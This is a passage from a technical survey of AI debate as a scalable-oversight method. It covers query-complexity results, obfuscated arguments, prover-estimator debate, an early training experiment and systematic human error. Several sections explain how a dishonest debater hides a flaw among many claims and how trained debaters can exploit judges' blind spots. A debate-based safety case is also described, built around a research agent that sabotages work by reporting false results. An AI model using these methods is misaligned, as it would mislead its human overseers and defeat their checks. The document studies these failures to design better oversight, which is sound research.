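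The number of human answers a debate needs doesn't grow with the length of M, while running M once with real people takes at most one answer per step. With the printed constants, debate saves human effort only if M would ask people more than about 20 million questions. The theorem also guarantees the right result only 60 per cent of the time, so a developer would have to run several debates and take the majority result. For the proof to hold, Alice, the honest debater, must give probabilities within about 0.08 percentage points of the true ones at every step.

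### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that the judge can look at and still get the right answer.

For example, the question might be whether a string of a million bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Debates failed on questions like this in Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters could only reveal individual facts. Here, Alice can also make claims about intermediate results. She keeps a running record by writing "odd" or "even" after each bit, and Bob names the position where she went wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn the position, since 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million, and then reads Alice's record before that position, the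 bit itself and her record after it, for a total of 23 bits. Without a debate, the judge would have to read all million bits.

The same method works for any calculation made of simple logical steps. The judge reads at most three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. In each case, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

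A judge must read at least 20 bits to decide a million-bit question whose answer depends on every bit. The number of bits that the proof guarantees is enough can be larger, depending on how much work it takes to judge the original debate. If that takes a trillion steps, the guarantee is 43 bits. The paper concludes that a million-bit question takes around 20 bits of reading however complex the problem is, but the proof doesn't always guarantee this. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely helps.

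These results again assume unbounded debaters, and they leave out the human oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both limitations as open problems in the 2026 paper. The theorem therefore limits how much the judge has to read, but not how much human judgment the debate needs. In the caffeine example, the judge might find the disputed study after reading a few dozen bits, but an expert would still have to read it to decide whether it is flawed.

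### Using one prover instead of two

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the judge needs a second debater. They argue that debate relies on the two AIs having equal abilities and proper incentives to oppose each other, and on one being truthful, and that these conditions may not be realistic.

When the whole problem is a program, a single AI is enough in theory. A theorem from around 1990 shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, as long as the judge can ask it random questions. The method rewrites the program as algebra, and the judge then needs answers at points that don't correspond to any real question. A person can't be rewritten as algebra, so the theorem fails once the problem includes a human oracle, though the PSPACE theorem for two debaters still holds. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment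 team as saying that results of this kind must still hold when an oracle is added to be relevant to AI safety.

No single-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle, because if the result depends on every one of H's answers being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of H's answers are wrong. They think this is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much.

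Their most efficient method for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs M and records every question for H along with its answer.
2. The prover sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes it practically impossible to change the record afterwards.
3. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic technique, that following M with the recorded answers leads to the claimed result.
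4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with H.

If ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200 answers, however many answers M requires. A prover with a false result must have got more than 1 per cent of the answers wrong, so it has at most about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 200 checks. Three separate runs, with 600 checks in total, reduce this to about 0.2 per cent. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks if M's later questions depend on earlier answers.

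Random checks work badly if a single error matters. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is worthless if any one is faulty. Checking 200 clauses at random has only a 20 per cent chance of finding a single bad clause, whereas a capable opponent would point straight to it. Random checks can replace the opponent when the argument is robust, meaning that no single error changes its conclusion.

| Method | Human answers the judge needs | Main conditions |
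|---|---|---|
| Full computation | Every answer M asks for | None |
| Debate when H never varies | 1 | An honest debater can run all of M |
| Debate when H varies, K = 1 | About 19.9 million | Debaters predict human answers very precisely |
| Single prover, ε = 1 per cent | 200 | 1 per cent of answers can be wrong without changing the result |

Chen and colleagues have another method that doesn't require robustness and needs only one answer from the oracle. But the oracle has to behave like a fairly simple polynomial, which is possible for a database but which no one has shown for human judgment.

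Li and colleagues point out that robustness is closely related to stability. An argument is stable if small errors in its supporting claims don't change its conclusion. Robustness treats every answer from H as equally important, while stability can give some claims more weight than others. They also prove that, for arguments built from layers of smaller claims, no method that treats human judgment purely as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. They conclude that further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

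### Instructions that people can follow

All of these proofs assume that someone can write M. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI's work on a task that nobody knows how to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address this by letting Alice propose the method. For example, a researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice would supply a plan and justify each part of it. M would then contain only the instructions to check every part of the justification and carry out the plan. The judge needs no more human answers than before, but people must still be able to check the entire argument given enough time.

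*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. It replies that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations. According to a widely held view in computer science, any computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown, so a version of the AI's reasoning that people can judge should exist, but it could be far too long to use. If the AI takes 100,000 steps and the slowdown is cubic, the human version takes a million billion steps, which the debater Alice could never write out. She could instead write out the short version and expand only the steps that her opponent Bob disputes, but some of those steps may be claims that neither debater knows how to check.

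## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out only the disputed steps saves work if Bob knows which steps to dispute. The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find any error. A real debater might be certain that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which of her steps is wrong.

*Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano about debates between people, describes what it calls the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a few wrong steps among too many to search, and neither debater knows where the errors are. The opposing debater can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

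### How to build one

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She then claims two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If both claims hold, so does F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows this, but he can't say which without settling A. Alice can then defend each claim the same way, using two new statements that nobody can settle. This gives her four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

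Barnes and Christiano give a more concrete example using RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Alice argues that the number has no factors by claiming there are none below some value X and none above it. Bob would have to factor the number to know which claim to dispute. Alice doesn't know either, so she isn't hiding anything that cross-examination could bring out. She can commit to her whole argument in advance and never contradict herself.

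### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem while testing debate on physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The debaters and judges were all people. The first judges, recruited online, did poorly, partly because some were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and missed at least one on an easy physics quiz. These judges could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

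Debaters arguing for wrong answers used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they made each side state a set of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Some debaters made true statements that together gave a false impression, so the new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. The researchers also changed how they scored probabilities. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will look better than an honest one 98 per cent of the time. Under the new scoring, the overconfident debater loses more in the other 2 per cent of cases than it gains in the 98 per cent.

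Researchers studying debate found no fix for obfuscated arguments, whose flaw nobody can find, and they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the wrong answer. After doing this many times, the debater has enough false assumptions to defend a false answer easily.

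Honest arguments were also hard to judge. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument had been written out, and it already contained about 30 claims. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom of the argument. At most, one debater was almost certain of a claim and the other gave it a 96 per cent probability. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

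The post gives worked examples but no win rates, and the researchers didn't systematically check whether other experts could find the flaws. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The experiments therefore show that people can build these arguments, but provide little evidence of how often such arguments would beat the best honest play.

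### Correct answers and a wrong verdict

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Bob can't tell which, so he picks one at random to dispute, and the judge, who always rules correctly on a single claim, decides whether it is true. Bob picks the false claim in one of every 1,024 debates on average, so Alice wins about 99.9 per cent of the time. If Alice instead has a true answer and a sound argument of the same length, she wins every time.

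The judge can't tell these two situations apart, because in both Alice says the argument holds, Bob says there is a mistake somewhere, and the claim they examine almost always turns out to be correct. Accepting such arguments gives up soundness, because false answers win, while rejecting them gives up completeness, because true answers with long arguments lose. Either way, the assumption that honesty wins fails, even though the judge answered every leaf question correctly.

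Repeating the debate doesn't help much. The judge would need 4,714 debates to have a 99 per cent chance of finding the false claim, but checking all 1,024 claims would be certain to find it. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can run that many checks doesn't need a complicated debate, because both sides can write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws. This is close to doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. But the original hope was that debate could handle arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

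Bob could try to persuade the judge that Alice's argument is of a suspicious kind. This might work in the RSA-2048 example, because he can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Someone would probably have found any mistake in his own proof, but nobody would expect to find the one in Alice's, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. In the physics debates, an expert's suspicion might come only from having solved many similar problems and feeling that this approach usually gets messy, and the judge can't check that feeling.

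The judge also cannot reject every argument that differs from how the debater reached the answer, because an honest expert may have used shortcuts learned from experience and then has to build a longer argument for someone who doesn't share them.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes who has to find the mistake. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true, instead of picking one to dispute. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, so Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

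The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
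4. A consistency check compares the probability Bob gave the current claim with the one his new figures imply. If the new figures differ in the direction Alice named, she earns an amount proportional to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. At the bottom, a person answers the leaf question. The same rule applies, with the human answer, counted as 1 or 0, in place of Bob's new figures.

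Bob loses whatever Alice earns, and the amount at stake grows by a fixed factor every round. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 description, this factor is r, which is greater than 2, so the stakes are proportional to r, r², r³ and so on. In the July 2026 version, the factor is ρ, a measure of how sensitive Alice's arguments are to mistakes. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels of subclaims, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the consistency checks and 1 for the human answer.

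Code review shows why this might help. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to any. The older rules would require the reviewer to find one, but under these rules the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer has to supply enough tests to show that those probabilities are too low.

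### Stability

Alice's arguments must also be stable. In this protocol, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors in different subclaims are related.

For example, Alice might claim that more than half of 12 studies found that caffeine helps students learn, citing eight that did. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. In the worst case, exactly two are wrong and any two are equally likely to be. Each study then has only a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The conclusion is four times as likely to be wrong as each study, so ρ is 4. If each study had at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4 per cent chance.

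Now suppose Alice's claim requires all 12 studies to be right. If exactly one is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has about an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is again certain to be wrong. Here ρ is 12, and for a similar argument with 1,024 parts it would be 1,024. Obfuscated arguments rely on a large ρ, since they need only one mistake among a great many claims.

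The original 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

### What honesty earns

Suppose Alice is right about the 12 studies and a person can judge each study directly, so there is only one level of subclaims. With ρ = 4, the opening reward is worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4 and the human answer up to 1. If Bob is honest, he gives Alice's claim a probability of 1, and she earns 1/16.

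Bob could reduce Alice's opening reward by lying. If he says her claim has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, her expected opening reward falls to 0.0125, which saves him 0.05. But he then has to give probabilities for the studies, and if he gives them truthfully, they imply that the claim is certain. Alice has said that his first figure was too low, so she earns a quarter of the 0.8 difference, or 0.2.

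To pass the consistency check, Bob has to keep lying. The smallest lie that works is to say there is an 80 per cent chance that two of the eight studies are wrong, which gives each a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Alice picks one, a person confirms it is right, and she earns the full difference of 0.2.

| Alice's expected earnings | Bob is honest | Bob lies only at the start | Bob lies throughout |
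|---|---|---|---|
| Opening reward | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Human answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

Either way, the lie spares Bob a loss of 0.05 but causes him a loss of 0.2. Stability means he can shrink his error by at most a factor of four from one level to the next. The stakes grow by the same factor, so he can't reduce the loss from lying by spreading the error across levels.

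Bob can gain by lying when the argument is unstable. Suppose Alice's claim is true but needs all of 20 subclaims to hold, and the stakes still grow by a factor of only four. Bob can say there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the 20 is wrong, which makes his probability for each subclaim wrong by only 0.04. He loses 0.04 by lying but saves 0.05, so Alice earns less than she should, even though she is right and knows it.

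### Why lying earns about zero

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible smaller factors into 12 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, and as far as either debater can tell, it could be any of them.

Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's answer a probability of 0, and she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check. Bob now gives each of her claims a probability of 11/12.

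Suppose Alice picks a range, says that 11/12 is too low, and someone can check that range. Eleven times out of 12 the range contains no factor, and she gains 1/12. The twelfth time it does, and she loses 11/12. On average she earns nothing, and the same is true if she says that 11/12 is too high. To profit, she would have to know something about where the factor is, and if Bob is as capable as she is, he can use the same knowledge to adjust his probabilities.

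The general proof is similar. It starts with a Bob who thinks every combination of answers is equally likely. If Alice has a strategy that profits substantially from his probabilities, the proof adjusts them to remove that profit, and repeats this until no such strategy is left. Each adjustment uses Alice's own strategy, and only a limited number are needed, so the resulting Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice.

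Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. It proves only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him another way. The limit on Bob's computing power also grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each round, because it contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for 12.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, and it relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob adapts to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, which is more than 95 per cent if ε is 1 per cent. But with ρ at 4 and three levels, the proof requires both debaters to be within about 0.00004 of their best possible reward, when a single human answer can be worth up to 1. It also requires suitable arguments to be available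 on all but about one question in 25,600. Training might work without meeting these conditions, but they are far stricter than anyone could expect to verify in practice.

### True claims without stable arguments

Barnes praised the technical work but thought the paper's title was misleading. She didn't think the result should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. As she understood the definition, it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct. She thought it seemed easy to find things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it had learned without any example translations. She allowed that such cases might be rare.

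Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she may lose, and the developer gets no help with that question. If she is wrong, Bob can keep her earnings close to zero, whether or not her argument is stable. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, and the post says that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

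This reply is correct, but it leaves most of Barnes's concern unanswered. She said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. A judge who rejected every argument would never accept a false one. Prover-estimator debate does much better, because it lets the judge accept stable arguments without checking all of them. How much better depends on how many important questions have stable arguments.

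In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving showed, using their definition of stability at the time, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The construction takes majority votes, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Otherwise, twelve studies that all used the same faulty exam data would count as twelve pieces of evidence instead of one.

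*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that questions might divide into those that need every detail to be right, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, such as scientific findings. Debaters could then prove the mathematical parts in Lean and debate the rest. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge can't see the book's proof, so the debaters, who can, have to argue about which proof would be most natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like on such a question.

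### Letting Bob choose at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that works for the same kinds of arguments. Bob no longer has to estimate any probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers have to support her claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the subclaims. If this is above a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately.
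3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice then has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the bottom, a person answers the leaf question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice claims that more than half of 300 studies on caffeine support her, and she lists 200 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 150 studies support her, so at least 50 of the 200 she listed don't. Bob can pick one of the 200 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing one that doesn't support her. He doesn't need to know anything about caffeine or which studies she got wrong.

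If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 studies support her, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. If her claim needs all 300 studies to be right, his chance could be as low as 1 in 300. With ρ set at 4, Alice loses immediately in both cases, even if she is telling the truth. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many uncertain judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

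For his calculation, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in the definition of stability. For the 300 studies, each of the 200 that Alice named gets a weight of 1/50, so the total is 4. When all 300 studies have to be right, each gets a weight of 1, so the total is 300.

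Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, which can be unequal. If Alice's conclusion also required the statistical method to be valid, that subclaim would get a weight of 1 by itself, bringing the total to 5. Bob would question the method one time in five and a study four times in five. Whatever Alice is lying about, he would have at least a 1 in 5 chance of picking a false subclaim.

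### The chance of catching a lie

Each time Alice defends a false claim, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, which she then has to defend. With d levels of subclaims, he reaches a false leaf question or catches Alice breaking a rule with probability at least ρ^(−d). If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this bound is 1 in 64.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a developer can run the debate many times and reject her answer if she loses even once. If a lying Alice has a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, 293 debates would catch the lie with 99 per cent probability. By contrast, checking every leaf question would take 27 million human answers if each claim had 300 subclaims.

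This relies on people always giving the answers that an honest Alice expects. If they gave different answers to just 1 per cent of leaf questions, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. The developer would then have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected from human inconsistency alone, which takes more debates. Consistently wrong answers would cause a different problem, because they count as correct in the proof.

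Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's method works even if he knows nothing about her strategy, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best probabilities depend on how she lies. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, so Alice can't gain by lying on a few carefully chosen ones. As in prover-estimator debate, she still has to find a stable argument and know the correct answer to every subclaim in it.

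### A limit on every such protocol

Li and colleagues prove their limit on black-box protocols under conditions that favour Bob and the judge. Bob is honest and helps the judge, both can see Alice's entire argument, and they can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. If the leaf questions are all different and every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they must still ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε.

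With ρ at 4 and three levels, any protocol needs at least 52 questions to be right 90 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues' protocol needs 147. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d, so a better protocol could reduce the number of questions only by a constant factor.

The proof starts from how often Bob and the judge would ask each leaf question if Alice's argument were correct. There is always some set of leaf answers that they would rarely check but that would overturn the conclusion if wrong. If Alice's mistakes are all in that set, the debate will usually look exactly as it would if she were right.

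Li and colleagues' lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human answer if people's answers never vary. The bound also counts the human judgments that Bob predicts for himself, and in doubly-efficient debate he has to predict all of them. The limit therefore applies to the combined work of Bob and the judge, and Bob's share becomes impossible when the argument is too long to write out. Removing Bob doesn't clearly avoid the problem either. The single-prover methods of Chen and colleagues need either an argument that still holds if some answers are wrong or an oracle with a simple algebraic form, and nobody has shown that human judgment has such a form.

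A better protocol would have to use something the proof leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that this might be Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol ignores. Barnes had hoped for a similar protocol, one that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain any mistake. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is right, so when they find no mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one. Such a protocol could accept long and delicate arguments of this kind while still rejecting obfuscated ones.

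### The first attempt at training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. The experiment used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice claimed that a particular answer was correct and split this claim into subclaims, and Bob gave each one a probability. Two commercial language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human in judging the lowest-level subclaims, using a majority vote over several checks.

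Alice and Bob started as copies of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou also tried versions with three billion and eight billion parameters. They updated Bob after every round of training and Alice after every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her as the theory requires. But they trained Bob directly to match the commercial models' correctness labels, rather than rewarding him with the opposite of Alice's score, because they reasoned that an estimator with accurate probabilities would be hard to fool.

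Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the errors in his probabilities fluctuated without clearly shrinking. Alice's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. The larger models had similar problems. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave every subclaim a probability near one half, even though he had access to the passage.

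Guan and Hou call this an incentive-optimization mismatch. A game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving the models a learning signal that leads them there. In their experiment, the problems also made each other worse. Poorly chosen subclaims led to unreliable labels. These made it harder for Bob to learn accurate probabilities, so Alice got little useful feedback.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from simpler explanations. Guan and Hou say the failure isn't only a matter of scale, yet they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Training in the main experiment ran for up to 100 rounds, so Alice was updated at most about 20 times. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds. A model that can't yet split a claim into relevant parts, or tell from a passage whether a statement is true, doesn't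 meet the theory's conditions.

The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. To save computing power, Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, which excluded the long chains of dependent claims where a flaw is hardest to find. They also didn't measure whether Alice was hiding flaws. They recommend first training Bob separately until his probabilities are accurate, then training him together with Alice, and only then trying arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

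## When the human answers are wrong in a pattern

Every protocol described so far ends with a person answering a leaf question. The proofs treat that answer as correct, but a developer who wants to rely on debate needs it to be true.

### What a safety case asks of people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three colleagues published in May 2025, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

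The argument has four claims. The last column shows what happens to each one if people's answers are systematically wrong.

| Claim | Main premises | If the human input is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the game's global equilibrium | Exploration guarantees | Can still be true |
| At that equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes | No obfuscated arguments, stability, good human input | No longer follows |
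| The agent's error rate stays low in use | Training continues during use | Training preserves the mistakes |
| An agent with so few mistakes can't do serious harm | A setting where harm takes many bad actions | Nobody knows how many mistakes there are |

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters have not passed up arguments that would have earned them much more reward. Without one, both debaters might avoid pointing out a certain kind of flaw, and training would never reinforce pointing it out. Nobody yet knows how to get such a guarantee. Good human input means that rewards based on people's answers, or on a model's predictions of those answers, favor correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates.

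The second claim has two steps. The first is that the agent's answers match those of the full computation, or of a slightly altered version of it. The second is that those answers are mostly true. When the human input is bad, the first step still holds but the second fails, so the agent reproduces a false answer. An exploration guarantee doesn't help, because the best-rewarded strategy includes exploiting people's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues similarly warn that more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward is bad.

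The developers' final check on the agent's work has the same weakness. They hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes every one. This catches the judge's random mistakes, but if the judge consistently misses some kind of falsehood, a paper containing that kind of falsehood passes every debate.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to support. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can compare people's answers with the right ones, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects they could look for known biases, but that would not reveal unknown ones. It's also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

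The sketch avoids some of the problem by covering only AI research, where Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased than on questions of value. But AI research includes safety research, and Irving, one of the sketch's four authors, fears that reviewers will be too optimistic about it.

### How debaters find the weak spots

UK AISI's research agenda page *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's May 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes that some causes lead to mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a predictable direction.

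Random mistakes average out over training as long as true answers win more often than false ones. If the judge gets the same questions wrong every time, further training only makes the system give the false answers more consistently. Adding judges may not help either. The *Computational Complexity Theory* page of UK AISI's agenda describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges.

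A systematic error can matter more in a debate than in ordinary life, because the debaters choose which questions the judge has to answer. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary questions and right on the rest. If trained debaters draw 40 per cent of their leaf questions from that 1 per cent, the same judge is wrong on 40 per cent of leaf questions.

If debaters make no question more than k times as common as it normally is, the judge's error rate can rise by at most a factor of k. To keep errors on leaf questions below 5 per cent when k is 40, the judge could be wrong on no more than one ordinary question in 800.

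Finding the weak spots needn't be hard. A debater can usually argue for a false claim in many ways. If the judge would wrongly accept a random 1 per cent of these arguments, a debater with 300 to choose from has a 95 per cent chance of having at least one that works.

Training rewards any win, including one that relies on a judge's blind spot, so a debater can learn to exploit the blind spot without setting out to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-generated research, where optimisation would make the remaining mistakes mostly ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

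Which side benefits depends on the protocol. If Alice writes the subclaims, she can steer a false argument towards claims that the judge will wrongly accept, which damages soundness. If Bob chooses which of her claims to dispute, he can pick a true one that the judge will wrongly reject, which damages completeness.

In the comments on the forum version of UK AISI's safety case, a reader asked why debate is needed in a field where human input is good, when people could supervise the AI directly. A co-author replied that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, and that people in a recursive debate have to judge only one subclaim, which is probably easier than judging the whole argument. Both are good reasons to expect debate to extend the range of questions that people judge well. But the co-author also said that the debaters pick the subclaim they are most likely to win on, and this may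 be one that the judge gets wrong.

Requiring stable arguments doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Alice again says, under the protocol of Li and colleagues, that 200 of 300 studies support her, but 60 of the 200 share a flaw that every judge overlooks. Her argument still looks stable. Bob loses no matter how many studies he picks, because the judge sees nothing wrong with any of them.

### A judge who goes by tone

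Even a simple bias can defeat prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities and Alice tries to show that they are wrong. Charlie Steiner, a reader, asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about judges who go by how positive or negative a claim sounds. He thought Bob would fail to defend himself by predicting what people would say, because their answers may be inconsistent with one another. Alice could then catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

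Suppose 90 per cent of judges would agree that a training method keeps a model honest in 19 tests out of 20, but only 20 per cent would agree that it lets the model lie in one test out of 20, which is the same result. Bob has to give a probability before Alice chooses the wording of her subclaim. If he says 0.9, she says this is too high and uses the second wording. If he says 0.2, she says this is too low and uses the first. His safest answer is 0.55, which is off by 0.35 whichever wording she chooses.

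As in the earlier caffeine example, the consistency check is worth up to 1/4 and the human answer up to 1. Bob does best by switching to the judges' figure for the restated claim and losing 0.35 × 1/4, or about 0.09, in the consistency check. In the caffeine example, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earned only about 0.06. Here she earns about 0.09 whether or not the method keeps models honest, so the reward gives her little reason to find out whether it does.

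Irving warned that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe. He also suggested that some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of systematic error, and pointed to his own proposal for such a protocol.

### Letting Bob overrule some answers

Irving's proposal in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts with a computation that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but isn't safe with the mistakes they actually make. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions they get wrong. If developers do know where people go wrong, as with a bias about tone, Irving hopes they can deal with it by other means.

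Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. Whenever a person would be asked one of these questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If people answer no more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly, Bob can choose those questions and correct the answers. The debate then runs as if people never made mistakes, so a false claim should lose. This works no matter how strongly the mistakes follow a pattern, which is its main advantage over averaging.

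The disadvantage is that Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong.

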